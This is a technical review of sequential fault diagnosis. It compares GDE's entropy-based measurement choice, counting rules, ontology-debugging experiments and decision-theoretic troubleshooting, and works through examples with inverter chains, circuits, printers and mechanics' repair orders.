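A chain of inverters shows how the rule behaves. De Kleer and Williams connect four of them, A, B, C and D, and label the wires a to e, so that A turns a into b, B turns b into c, and so on. The input a is 1, so the correct values are b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 and e = 1. Each inverter has a prior failure probability of 0.01. They give these costs:

| Measure | Only the input known | e = 0 (wrong) | e = 1 (correct) | e = 0, and A fails at 0.025 |
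|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.998 | 0.36 |
| d | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.999 | 0.53 |
| e | 0.93 | already read | already read | already read |

Before the technician has seen anything wrong, every measurement's score is close to 1 (lower is better), because the chain is probably working. The best measurement is the output e, because a wrong value is about four times as likely there as at b. This outweighs the fact that a wrong value at b would be more informative, since it would prove that A is faulty rather than only that at least one of the four is.

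Suppose e reads 0. The costs are easy to check by assuming that only one inverter is faulty, which makes each of them a suspect with probability 1/4. If A or B is faulty, c has the wrong value, and if C or D is faulty, c has the right one. Measuring c therefore splits the suspects evenly:

cost(c) = 1 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.307

Only a fault in A gives b the wrong value, so b splits them one against three:

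cost(b) = 1 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = 0.438

Including candidates with several faults raises these scores slightly, to 0.314 and 0.443. By symmetry, d has the same score as b, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.44 in the table is a small inaccuracy. The score for c is close to 0.307, the minimum for a digital signal. The formula here leads to the same choice as the technician's old habit of testing the middle of the chain.

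If e reads 1 instead, the output is correct and the costs return to nearly 1. Measuring c is still marginally best, because two faults could be canceling each other.

When failure rates differ, the formula improves on the habit of measuring the middle of the chain. If A's prior failure probability is 0.025, then after measuring e = 0 the candidate [A] has a probability of about 45%. Measuring b now gives a nearly even split, about 46% against 54%, while measuring c gives 64% against 36%. The best wire to measure is therefore b, next to A, rather than c.

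In the corrected paper, de Kleer and Williams mislabel this last case as e = 1 in its heading. With a correct output, the chain would most likely have no fault, and every cost would be near 1, as in the fourth column of the table. The printed costs fit e = 0, the label they used in 1987, so the mistake must have been introduced in the correction.

The choice also depends on how completely the program works out what each candidate predicts. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter with a rule that calculates its output from its input but not the reverse. Even if the technician has measured the output as 1, GDE doesn't predict that the input is 0, so it never evaluates measuring there. Missing predictions make U larger than it should be. De Kleer and Williams say a program could avoid this, but only with a prohibitive amount of computation.

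### The circuit, one reading at a time

De Kleer and Williams also give the costs at every stage of the circuit session in which the real fault is [A2, M2], with the same failure rate of 0.01 and m = 16 as before. M2's output is 2 too low and A2's output is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G. (The formulas printed for the two faults, Y = B × C − 2 and G = Y × Z + 2, don't produce the stated readings. Y = B × D − 2 and G = Y + Z + 2 do.)

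The table gives the cost of each remaining measurement at each stage. The last column gives the current entropy in natural logarithms, using the shortcut likelihood of 1 for uncommitted candidates.

| Latest reading | F | G | X | Y | Z | Current entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| F = 10 | – | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| G = 12 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
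| X = 6 | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Y = 4 | – | – | – | – | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Z = 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.17 |

Before any reading is taken, F and G tie as the measurements expected to leave the least uncertainty. Each depends on three components, so it is more likely to be wrong than X, Y or Z, which depend on one multiplier each. GDE measures F first.

After F is measured as 10, the single faults [A1], [M1] and [M2] are equally probable and account for nearly all the probability. Measuring G, X or Y would separate one of them from the other two. G would be 10 for [M2] and 12 for the others, X would be 4 for [M1] and 6 for the others, and Y would be 4 for [M2] and 6 for the others. Measuring Z is almost useless because it would be 6 for all three. G is slightly better than X or Y because more candidates predict no value for G, which makes it more likely that the reading will rule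 out all three single faults.

Once G is measured as 12, X is by far the best next measurement because only X separates [A1] from [M1]. An even split between two values would score 0.31, where lower is better. X scores 0.28 because it also has a small chance of reading neither 4 nor 6.

Measuring X = 6 rules out [M1] and leaves [A1] with a posterior probability of 0.942. The next six candidates are pairs, each with a probability of about 0.0095. Neither remaining measurement looks useful. Measuring Y is expected to reduce the entropy by only 0.10, because there is a 98% chance that Y is 6, which would confirm that A1 is faulty.

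Measuring Y gives 4, the unlikely reading. Only a fault in M2 can now explain this, and since G is correct, A2 or M3 must be faulty too. [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] are equally probable, and measuring Z would distinguish them. De Kleer and Williams give the score for measuring Z as 0.141, as they did in 1987, but the formula gives 0.28, as it does for other nearly even splits. The error doesn't affect the session because Z is the only measurement left.

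After measuring Z = 6, [A2, M2] has a probability of 0.970. Further measurements with these inputs can't remove the remaining 3%, because A1, M1 and M3 have all produced correct values but each still has a 0.01 probability of a fault that shows only on other inputs.

The entropy rose from 0.28 to 1.27 when F turned out to be wrong, and from 0.33 to 0.83 when Y read 4. These rises are compatible with a rule that minimizes expected entropy. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that an observation always brings information but can still leave the observer more uncertain. Only the average entropy over all possible observations is guaranteed not to rise. If Y had read 6, the entropy would have fallen to about 0.22. Averaging this with the 0.83 left by Y = 4, which had a probability of about 2%, gives 0.23, a fall of 0.10, as calculated before the measurement.

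### When a measurement is good enough

Scoring every possible measurement takes time on a large device. De Kleer and Williams suggest accepting the first reasonable measurement that scores below 0.7. They write this threshold as 1 − log 0.5 and say that such a measurement splits the candidates in half on average.

The number doesn't match the description. The logarithm of 0.5 is negative, so 1 − log 0.5 is greater than 1 in any standard base. With a plus sign, the expression is 0.70 in base 10, which is probably where the threshold came from. But GDE uses natural logarithms, which give 1 + ln 0.5 = 0.31 for an even split. De Kleer and Williams had given the same threshold in 1987.

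In GDE's units, a threshold of 0.7 is therefore much looser than intended. It accepts a measurement that splits the candidates as unevenly as 9% against 91%. On the inverter chain after e = 0, it accepts whichever of b, c and d the program considers first. A threshold of 0.31 would be too strict, because even c, the middle of the chain, scores 0.314. A threshold of about 0.35 would accept only c on the chain, and G, X and Y in the circuit after F = 10.

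After X = 6, when the cheapest measurement costs 0.90, no threshold of this kind helps the technician decide whether to measure anything more.

### When to stop

With a stopping threshold of 0.9, the technician would stop after X = 6 and wrongly blame A1. One such case doesn't refute the method, because a probability of 0.942 allows for some errors. If the assumptions are right, then among 1,000 devices with F = 10, G = 12 and X = 6:

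- about 942 have a faulty A1 and no other fault
- about 39 have a faulty A1 and at least one other fault
- about 19 have a working A1

The device in the session belongs to the last group. To show that the method was at fault, someone would have to diagnose many devices and find that candidates given a probability of about 0.94 were correct clearly less often than that. Taking more measurements on average than a rival method would also count against it, but a single unlucky session can't show that either.

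The example is more useful for setting the threshold. Reading Y would identify all 19 devices with a working A1, because a working A1 with X = 6 and F = 10 requires Y to be 4. The technician would take 1,000 readings to avoid 19 wrong diagnoses, about 53 readings for each. The extra reading is therefore worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about 53 times as much as a measurement. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.9 suits a case where a wrong diagnosis costs about ten times as much as a measurement that would prevent it.

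These figures use a likelihood of 1 for uncommitted candidates. Under the 1/m rule, only about one device in 800 with these readings has a working A1, so the extra reading is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about 800 measurements. The choice between the two likelihoods can therefore affect whether a technician should take another measurement, even though it may rarely affect which measurement comes next.

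A wrong diagnosis would do fairly little harm in this circuit, as long as the technician tests it after the repair. If the technician replaced A1 and the fault was elsewhere, F would still be 10, and the technician would have lost one adder and some time. A wrong diagnosis does much more harm if nobody can test the device before it goes back into service, so the threshold should be higher in that case. The entropy formula can't be used to set the threshold, because it depends only on the probabilities of the candidates and not on the consequences of picking the wrong one.

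## Doing without exact failure probabilities

GDE uses the components' prior failure probabilities to rank candidates, choose measurements and decide when to stop, but a technician often has only a vague idea of these probabilities. *Using Crude Probability Estimates to Guide Diagnosis* (de Kleer, 1990) shows how to choose measurements without exact figures. If all components fail independently with the same very small probability, only the candidates with the fewest faults matter, and a technician can choose a measurement by counting those candidates.

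### Counting the candidates with the fewest faults

Each additional fault multiplies a candidate's prior probability by p/(1 − p). This factor shrinks as p does, so for very small p the candidates with the fewest faults hold nearly all the probability. They share it equally as long as uncommitted candidates get a likelihood of 1.

Suppose N of these smallest candidates remain, and c(v) of them predict that a quantity x has the value v. If they all predict some value, the probability of reading v is c(v)/N, and the expected entropy simplifies to:

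He(x) = (1/N) × Σ c(v) log c(v)

The failure probability no longer appears in the formula, so a technician only has to count how many of the smallest candidates predict each value. The table compares the scores from counting with those from the full formula at p = 0.01, for the circuit in which A2 and M2 are faulty. A lower score is better, and a score of 1 means the measurement is expected to give no information.

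| Latest reading | Smallest candidates | Costs from counting | Costs from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [] | 1.00 for everything | F and G 0.88; X, Y and Z 0.95 |
| F = 10 | [A1], [M1], [M2] | G, X and Y 0.36; Z 1.00 | G 0.28; X and Y 0.34; Z 0.95 |
| G = 12 | [A1], [M1] | X 0.31; Y and Z 1.00 | X 0.28; Y 0.94; Z 0.97 |
| X = 6 | [A1] | Y and Z 1.00 | Y 0.90; Z 0.94 |
| Y = 4 | [A2, M2], [M2, M3] | Z 0.31 | Z 0.28 |

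After a reading of F = 10, counting ranks G, X and Y equally, while the full formula ranks G slightly ahead. If there is only one fault, the tie doesn't matter, because finding the fault takes 1.67 readings on average whichever of the three the technician reads first. After a reading of G = 12, both methods rank X first.

Counting doesn't help before the first symptom, when the only smallest candidate is [] and every measurement looks useless. It doesn't help after X = 6 either. Only [A1] is left, so a technician who relied on counting would have no reason to read Y, which would show that A1 is working.

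The approximation also gets worse as devices get larger. In the circuit with p = 0.01, the three single faults account for 97% of the probability after observing F = 10. In a chain of 100 inverters with the same failure rate and a wrong output, there is only a 58% chance that exactly one inverter is faulty.

### Two other counting rules

*A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2010) assumes small, equal failure probabilities because reliable rates may be hard to obtain. In one example, a circuit of four inverters and four AND gates, a single wrong output leaves 200 of the 256 candidates, but only one of the 200 has a single fault, in the gate that drives that output.

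Their programs try to minimize the expected number of smallest candidates left after the measurement. If the candidates are equally likely, this number is Σ c(v)²/N. After F = 10 it is 1.67 for G, X or Y, and 3 for Z. For a quantity with two possible values, this rule and expected entropy both favor the most even split. With more values, they can favor different measurements. Suppose one measurement would split ten candidates 5–5 and another 7–1–1–1. The first leaves fewer candidates on average (5 against 5.2), but the second leaves lower expected entropy (1.36 against 1.61).

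The split-in-half rule uses even less information. It counts minimal candidates of any size and picks the measurement that comes closest to eliminating half of them whatever the result. In the circuit, after the technician observes G = 12, the rule picks Y. With p = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that Y will be 6, and the technician will then have to measure X anyway.

But when the real faults are in A2 and M2, split-in-half needs two measurements after G, while GDE needs three. Measuring Y gives 4, which leaves [A2, M2] and [M2, M3], and measuring Z shows which is correct. Ignoring the probabilities helps here because the true candidate was improbable.

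### Rough probabilities on a spacecraft

A technician may know that one kind of failure is about ten times as common as another without knowing either rate exactly. The lecture slide *Using the simple cost model for MI* (mode identification, or working out which mode each component is in) ranks candidates by adding up the costs of their modes. A mode's cost is the negative logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the component's most probable mode. Adding these costs ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the modes' probabilities.

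For example, the inverter is good with probability 0.99, fails in its usual way with probability 0.008, and fails in a rarer way with probability 0.001. The negative base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are about 0, 2.1 and 3.0. Rounding them to 0, 2 and 3 keeps the order, and one rare failure (3) still ranks ahead of two usual ones (2 + 2 = 4). If every failure is given the same number, diagnoses are ranked by how many faults they contain.

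The slide cites Williams and Nayak's 1996 work on Livingstone, a diagnosis program that NASA flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999. Livingstone was part of an experiment in which software planned the spacecraft's activities, diagnosed failures and tried to recover from them. NASA required a successor, Livingstone 2, to list several candidate faults, indicate how likely each was relative to the others, and revise the list as evidence came in.

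The flight showed that this kind of diagnosis could run on board a spacecraft, but it didn't test whether exact failure rates would have produced better diagnoses. *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* reports that no spacecraft project went on to use Livingstone in operations. The paper proposes estimating the most a perfect onboard diagnosis system could have been worth to a mission that has already flown. If that figure is low, better failure rates can't make the system worthwhile.

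### Experiments on faulty ontologies

Researchers have compared entropy with split-in-half most directly on ontologies, which are sets of logical statements (axioms) about how concepts are related. Each axiom corresponds to a component, and a candidate is a set of axioms that someone must change to repair the ontology. A measurement is a question to an expert about whether a statement should follow from the corrected ontology.

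*RIO* (Rodler, Shchekotykhin and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with six axioms that together imply that a PhD student both is and isn't a member of a department. Removing any one axiom removes the contradiction, so there are six single-fault candidates. Asking whether the person should count as both a researcher and a student splits the candidates three against three, while asking whether the person should count as a PhD splits them five against one.

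*Query strategy for sequential ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2010) compared the two rules on seven real ontologies. It assigned failure probabilities to the elements of the logical language, such as "not" and "there exists", because people misuse some of these more than others. An axiom's failure probability then follows from those of the elements it contains.

For each test, they ranked the minimal candidates by prior probability and picked the true one at random from one of three groups. The favorable group held the most probable candidates, with about a third of the total probability. The neutral group held the next third, and the misleading group held the rest. The table gives the average number of questions over 30 tests when the elements had moderately unequal probabilities. The first number in each pair is for entropy and the second is for split-in-half.

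| Ontology | Minimal candidates | Favorable priors | Neutral priors | Misleading priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 6 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 3.1 / 2.7 |
| Koala | 10 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.6 | 4.1 / 3.2 |
| Sweet-JPL | 13 | 3.4 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 3.7 |
| miniTambis | 48 | 3.0 / 5.6 | 3.2 / 5.7 | 4.9 / 5.7 |
| University | 90 | 2.8 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 6.3 | 7.1 / 6.7 |
| Economy | 864 | 3.0 / 12.6 | 3.2 / 13.5 | 12.7 / 16.4 |
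| Transportation | 1,782 | 4.8 / 13.5 | 5.8 / 14.1 | 15.6 / 17.7 |

With favorable or neutral priors, the entropy strategy needed fewer questions than split-in-half on every ontology, and eight to ten fewer on the two largest. With misleading priors it needed more on four of the seven, but by less than one question on average. The difference could be much larger in individual sessions. With strongly unequal and misleading priors, one entropy session on the University ontology took 22 questions, while split-in-half never took more than 10 in the same setting.

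Entropy's advantage in the table comes partly from choosing better questions and partly from stopping earlier. The entropy program stopped when its leading candidate was far enough ahead of the second. Split-in-half doesn't rank candidates, so it had to continue until one was left or no question could separate the rest. Shchekotykhin and colleagues give this as the main reason for split-in-half's poor results on the large ontologies.

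When the user supplied no information and every element got the same failure probability, entropy still needed only 4.0 questions on Economy, against 14.8 for split-in-half, and 6.8 on Transportation, against 15.4. Equal probabilities for the elements don't make the candidates equally probable, because some candidates contain more axioms, or more complicated ones. The exception was Sweet-JPL, where all 13 minimal candidates have eight axioms and a similar structure, and entropy needed 4.0 questions against 3.6 for split-in-half.

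This supports de Kleer's assumption of equal failure rates more than it supports ignoring probability. Even a crude assumption lets the program treat a candidate with two faults as less likely than one with a single fault, and split-in-half discards that information.

A later version of the study, *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), concludes that entropy performs better unless the true candidate is near the bottom of the prior ranking. The user can't check this in advance because the true candidate isn't known yet.

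### Trusting the priors less when they fail

Rodler and colleagues designed RIO, short for "risk optimization", to deal with this problem. *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging* (2016) describes a question as risky if an unfavorable answer would eliminate only a few of the leading candidates. RIO limits this risk with a number c, the minimum share of the leading candidates that a question must eliminate even if the answer is unfavorable. It works as follows:

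1. Find the question with the best entropy score.
2. If that question is certain to eliminate at least the share c, ask it.
3. Otherwise, look at the questions that do meet the limit, keep those that exceed it by the least, and ask the one with the best entropy score. If no question meets the limit, ask the original one.
4. After the answer, lower c if about half the candidates or more were eliminated, and raise it if the answer eliminated clearly fewer.

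So RIO behaves like the entropy rule while the priors are working well, and more like split-in-half when they aren't.

In the PhD example, suppose two of the axioms have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.15, and the other four have 0.001 each. The real fault is in one of the four. The entropy rule starts with a question that splits the candidates two against four, because this divides the probability very slightly more evenly (0.609 to 0.391) than the question that splits them three against three (0.612 to 0.388). It needs four questions in total. RIO, with c initially set to 0.4 because the user distrusts the priors, asks the three-against-three question first and needs three questions.

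Rodler and colleagues tested all three rules on ontologies that software had merged automatically, which often introduces contradictions. In 27 sessions with good priors, entropy averaged 3.7 questions, split-in-half 5.7 and RIO 3.0. They also ran seven sessions on ontologies with more than 17,000 axioms, using deliberately poor priors. These priors treated the original axioms as ten times as likely to be faulty as the links added by the software, although the faults were in the links. Entropy averaged 11.9 questions, split-in-half 18.3 and RIO 8.1. In all seven sessions, RIO did at least as well as the better of the other two rules. Seven sessions is a small sample, but the result suggests that a program can start from doubtful probabilities and correct for them during the session.

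### A comparison without early stopping

Rodler and Schmid (2018), in *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis*, compared eight rules on four of the same ontologies. They continued every session until only one minimal candidate was left, so early stopping can't explain the differences they found. They simulated the expert's answers in three settings. If the priors gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the simulated expert answered "yes" 80% of the time in the plausible setting, 50% in the random setting, and 20% in the implausible setting.

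No rule was best everywhere. The plausible setting had 12 scenarios, which combined four ontologies with three degrees of inequality between the priors. Entropy was within 3% of the best rule in five of them. A rule that picks the question whose slightly likelier answer would eliminate the most candidates came that close in seven, and split-in-half in none. The choice of rule matters more when some failures are much more common than others. The worst rule needed about 60% more questions than the best when all the elements had equal failure probabilities, and 90% to 176% more when the probabilities were unequal.

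The other two settings are harder to interpret because, unlike in the 2010 experiments, the answers don't come from a fault fixed in advance. In the random setting, the best or nearly best rule was always one that tries to isolate a single probable candidate. But the simulated expert said "yes" half the time, whereas if ten candidates are equally likely, the answer to "is it this one?" should be "yes" one time in ten. This makes such rules look better than they would be with a real fault. In the implausible setting, choosing questions at random was best or nearly best in eight of the 12 scenarios, but this is weak evidence for asking random questions about a real device.

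### When exact probabilities are worth obtaining

The chain of four inverters shows how many readings a better estimate can save. Suppose the output is wrong, exactly one inverter is faulty, and B, C and D each have a failure probability of 0.01. A technician who starts in the middle, at c, always needs two readings. One who starts at b, next to A, needs only one reading if A is faulty but may need three if it isn't.

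| A's failure probability | Average readings, starting at b | Readings, starting at c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.61 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.025 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2 |

Starting at b is better if A is more than about twice as likely to fail as each of the others, so the technician only needs to know whether A is above or below that point. If A's failure probability is 0.025, knowing it saves a tenth of a reading, which would hardly justify a study of how often inverters fail. If it is 0.1, knowing it saves almost two-thirds of a reading, but a rough estimate would have led to the same choice. A badly wrong estimate can add about as many readings as a good one saves. If the technician believes the probability is 0.1 when it is actually 0.001, starting at b takes 0.61 more readings than starting at c.

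Exact failure probabilities are more useful for deciding when to stop measuring than for choosing the next measurement. In the five-part circuit after G = 12, X is the best measurement whether the components fail with probability 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. But after X = 6, the chance that A1 is working depends heavily on the failure rate. With a likelihood of 1 for uncommitted candidates, that chance is 0.2%, 1.9% or 14.6%, respectively. Reading Y before replacing A1 is therefore worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about 500 readings at the lowest failure rate, 50 at the middle one, and seven at the highest.

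## Weighing what observations and repairs cost

GDE's entropy score does not include the prices of measurements and repairs. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) presents a method for getting a device working at the lowest expected cost, counting both observations and repairs. Under this method, knowing which part is faulty is useful only if it changes what the technician does next. The approach is known as decision-theoretic troubleshooting, after the article that presented it to a wider audience, *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995). The article opens with an office worker whose report won't print, and estimates that help desks cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

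### Probability divided by cost

Suppose a device has stopped working and exactly one of three parts is faulty. The technician can't inspect the parts, but can replace one and see whether the device works again.

| Part | Probability that it is faulty | Cost of replacing it | Probability divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main board | 0.5 | $100 | 0.005 |
| Cable | 0.3 | $20 | 0.015 |
| Fuse | 0.2 | $10 | 0.020 |

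A technician who starts with the most probable fault replaces the board, then the cable, then the fuse. The expected cost is the price of each replacement times the chance of getting that far:

100 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = $112

Heckerman and colleagues start with the part that has the highest ratio of probability to cost. The order is then fuse, cable, board:

10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = $76

The other four orders cost between $77 and $111. The cheapest order takes an average of 2.3 replacements, compared with 1.7 for most-probable-first, so a technician who counted only replacements would choose a more expensive order.

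The ratio works because of how the costs compare for any two adjacent parts in the order, j and k. Trying j first saves the cost of k when j is faulty, an average saving of p(j) × C(k). It wastes the cost of j when k is faulty, an average loss of p(k) × C(j). So j should come first if p(j)/C(j) is greater than p(k)/C(k). Any order that breaks this rule has two adjacent parts that the technician could swap to save money on average. Heckerman and colleagues credit the general result to Kalagnanam and Henrion's *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (1988, posted online in 2013).

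The proof needs three assumptions:

- Exactly one component is faulty.
- The cost of a repair doesn't depend on what the technician has already done.
- Between repairs, the technician observes only whether the device now works.

The formula also treats that last check as free and assumes that replacing the faulty part always fixes the device.

The second assumption often fails in practice. If two parts sit behind the same cover, the second is cheaper to replace while the cover is off, so ordering repairs by their ratios may not be best. Ottosen's thesis on decision-theoretic troubleshooting builds on later work about dependent actions and "cost clusters", groups of actions that share a cost such as removing the cover.

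Heckerman and colleagues also allow for a service call, which fixes any fault at a fixed price. The technician should call when 1 divided by that price is greater than every remaining ratio. If the call costs $90, the technician would still try the fuse and the cable first, but then call for service instead of buying a $100 board, which lowers the expected cost to $71.

### When an observation is worth its price

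If the technician already knew which part was faulty, the expected cost would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = $58. That is $18 less than the expected cost of $76 under the ratio order, so no observation of this device can be worth more than $18, however much uncertainty it removes.

Most observations reveal less than that. To value one, Heckerman and colleagues work out the best repair order after each possible result and average the costs:

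expected cost = price of the observation + Σ P(result) × (expected repair cost after that result)

Suppose a test shows whether the board is faulty. If it is, the technician pays $100. If it isn't, the fault is in the fuse or the cable, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and trying the fuse first costs an average of 10 + 0.6 × 20 = $22. The average over both test results is $61, compared with $76 without the test, so the test is worth up to $15. The table gives the same calculation for a test of each part, along with the expected fall in entropy, calculated with natural logarithms.

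| Test | Expected fall in entropy | Expected repair cost afterwards | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the board faulty? | 0.69 | $61 | $15 |
| Is the cable faulty? | 0.61 | $63 | $13 |
| Is the fuse faulty? | 0.50 | $68 | $8 |

Entropy ranks the three tests here in the same order as their value, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth its price. If the board test costs $20 and the cable test costs $5, the board test raises the total cost to $81 and the cable test lowers it to $68.

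Finding the best complete plan is NP-hard in general, as Vomlelová and Vomlel proved in *Troubleshooting*, so Heckerman and colleagues use one-step lookahead:

1. Calculate the expected cost of repairing in ratio order, with no further observations.
2. For each available observation, calculate the expected cost of making it and then repairing in the best order.
3. Take the first step of the cheapest of these plans.
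4. Update the probabilities and start again, unless the device now works.

This procedure needs no separate threshold for stopping. The technician stops observing and starts repairing when no observation is worth its price.

A different ratio applies when the technician inspects each part just before repairing it. The technician must eventually pay to repair the faulty part, so only the inspection cost should affect the order. Breese and Heckerman's *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment* (1996, posted online in 2013) therefore divides the probability by the inspection cost alone. If inspecting the board costs $5, its ratio is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and it goes first, for an expected total of $66. The 1994 report divided by the inspection cost plus the expected repair cost, which is $55 for the board. That would put the board last and raise the expected total to $78.50,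 more than replacing parts without any inspection.

### Observations that change the device

Repairs violate GDE's assumption that a measured quantity keeps its value. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of a fuel gauge that reads empty. After the driver fills the tank, the old reading no longer describes the tank, but it is still evidence about whether the gauge is stuck. They handle this with two linked copies of the model, one from before the repair and one from after. The copies share whatever the repair doesn't change, such as how the gauge responds to fuel.

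Breese and Heckerman use the same device for experiments in which the technician changes a setting, watches what happens and changes it back. Their example is a computer that can't print to a network printer. They compare three ways to begin, measuring cost in minutes:

| First step | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| Start repairs, by checking that the printer is on and online | 13.62 |
| Find out where the printer is, then repair | 13.71 |
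| Try printing locally, then repair | 12.98 |

Finding out where the printer is isn't worth the time it takes. Local printing has a 0.42 probability of working. If it works, the computer itself probably isn't the cause, and the expected remaining work is 7.07 minutes. If it fails, a bad driver or another local problem becomes more likely, and the expected remaining work is 13.83 minutes. The average is about 11 minutes, and changing the setting and restoring it adds 2, for a total of about 13.

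In simulated printing problems, a planner that could suggest such experiments averaged 13.4 minutes, compared with 14.4 minutes for one that couldn't. Breese and Heckerman call the saving modest but point out that millions of printing problems occur every year. Microsoft distributed a version of the printing model, without these experiments, in a support kit for Windows 95.

### Simulated cars and real mechanics

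Heckerman and colleagues applied their method to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines, and reported detailed costs for cars that won't start. They used a probability model to simulate 1,000 faulty cars and compared three planners. The static planner tried the parts cheapest to inspect first, and broke ties by repair cost. The random planner tried parts in random order.

| Planner | Average cost |
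|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic | $154 |
| Static | $298 |
| Random | $457 |
| Knowing every fault in advance | $127 |

The decision-theoretic planner spent only $27 more than someone who already knew what was wrong. It had a large advantage, though, because it used the same probability model that had generated the faults. The two methods it was compared with were also weak, since neither used probabilities. A planner that chose observations by entropy would have been a harder test, but the experiment didn't include one.

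Kalagnanam and Henrion interviewed three experienced motorcycle mechanics to compare their habits with the ratio order. One declined to give any rules, saying that long experience let him locate each fault exactly. The other two each gave a fixed order of checks for five symptoms, and estimated how likely each fault was and how many minutes it took to check.

One mechanic thought an air leak was the most likely cause of poor idling (53%) and would take 15 minutes to check. Yet his rule was to check for it third, after the idle-speed adjustment (26%, 15 minutes) and a clogged jet (11%, 30 minutes). By his own figures, his order takes 50 minutes on average, and the ratio order takes 32.

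Across both mechanics and all five symptoms, the ratio order cut the expected time by an average of 14%. It is provably the best order for whatever estimates the mechanics gave, so it could not have increased the expected time. The experiment therefore measures how much longer the mechanics' usual orders would take than the best order according to their own estimates, without timing any actual repairs.

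The estimates could be wrong. The two mechanics disagreed even about which faults were more common, perhaps because dealerships see newer motorcycles than independent garages do. Kalagnanam and Henrion tested the effect of such errors by varying the probabilities and times at random. The ratio order kept its advantage as long as the typical error was less than a factor of about 2.5, so rough figures are often good enough here too.

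When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed the new orders to the mechanics, one agreed that they were better. The other rejected them because he preferred to follow the chain of cause and effect through the engine. The researchers also suggest that the mechanics' orders may have evolved to bring in as much money per repair as customers would accept, in which case a slower diagnosis wouldn't be a mistake.

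### What minimum entropy leaves out

Later work on entropy often keeps GDE's goal of taking as few measurements as possible. Siddiqi and Huang, for instance, define the cost of a diagnosis as the number of measurements. Counting measurements is reasonable on a circuit board where every reading means touching another wire with the same instrument, but much less so for a car, where looking at the headlights takes seconds and removing a fuel pump takes hours.

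Entropy also counts all uncertainty equally, even between faults with the same remedy. If two chips on the main board are equally suspect, a measurement that separates them gets a nearly ideal score of 0.31, but it does not help a technician who will replace the whole board either way.

Sherlock avoids this waste if the user groups the two faults together, but grouping can't represent how much a misdiagnosis costs. Replacing a working fuse wastes $10 and replacing a working board wastes $100, so mistaking a bad fuse for a bad board costs much more than the reverse. The entropy of the candidates doesn't depend on which part is more expensive.

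Entropy has the advantage of requiring fewer numbers than decision theory. Kalagnanam and Henrion admit that decision theory can create "a voracious appetite for numbers", particularly in medicine, where it requires a cost for every combination of disease and treatment. They think devices are easier, because every plan usually ends with the same repair and only the costs of the tests differ. Lu and Przytula (2006), in *Focusing Strategies for Multiple Fault Diagnosis*, accept that decision theory calls for real gains and losses, but substitute entropy where those are hard to obtain.

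### Adding costs to the entropy score

Lu and Przytula, whose diagnostic system for diesel locomotives has a model with 2,147 variables, also put the price of a test into the score:

score = (expected fall in entropy)/(current entropy) − α × (price of the test)

The user has to choose α, which sets how much information a dollar should buy. For the device with three suspect parts, the board test removes 67% of the entropy for $20 and the cable test removes 59% for $5. If α is 0.001, the board test scores higher, although it costs more than it saves. If α is 0.01, the cable test scores higher. The decision-theoretic calculation needs no α, because the repair costs already determine what the information is worth in dollars. Subtracting the price also doesn't help with the two chips on the board, because a cheap enough test would still get a high score.

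Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *Inexpensive Cost-Optimized Measurement Proposal for Sequential Model-Based Diagnosis*, avoid choosing an exchange rate by optimizing the expected number of queries and the cost per query separately. A query in their method can combine several checks, and its answer is "yes" only if every check comes out as expected. The entropy score depends only on how a query splits the leading candidates, while its cost depends only on the checks it contains. The program can therefore work in two steps:

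1. Find the split of the candidates with the best entropy score, or one very close to it.
2. Among all the queries that produce this split, choose the cheapest.

In one of their examples, the candidates are [1, 2, 5], [1, 3, 5] and [3, 4, 5], and the goal is to separate the first from the other two. Checking that components 3 and 4 both work would do this, but checking component 3 alone is enough, because it works in the first candidate and is faulty in the other two. The second step therefore drops the check on component 4.

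The user can measure the effort a query takes by its total time, the difficulty of its hardest check, or the number of checks. An optional third step looks for equivalent queries that use easier kinds of check, such as reading built-in sensors.

Rodler and colleagues tested the method on eight faulty knowledge bases with up to 33,203 axioms. With up to 80 leading candidates, the first two steps always took less than 0.03 seconds. The researchers used the number of checks as the cost. They measured how quickly the program found each query, but not the total cost of a diagnosis.

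This addresses the complaint that entropy does not account for prices, but only when several queries are equally informative. The program never chooses a less informative query to save money. For the device with three suspect parts, it would choose the $20 board test over the $5 cable test, and the technician would spend $81 on average instead of $68.

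## Scoring how unusual a network's activations are

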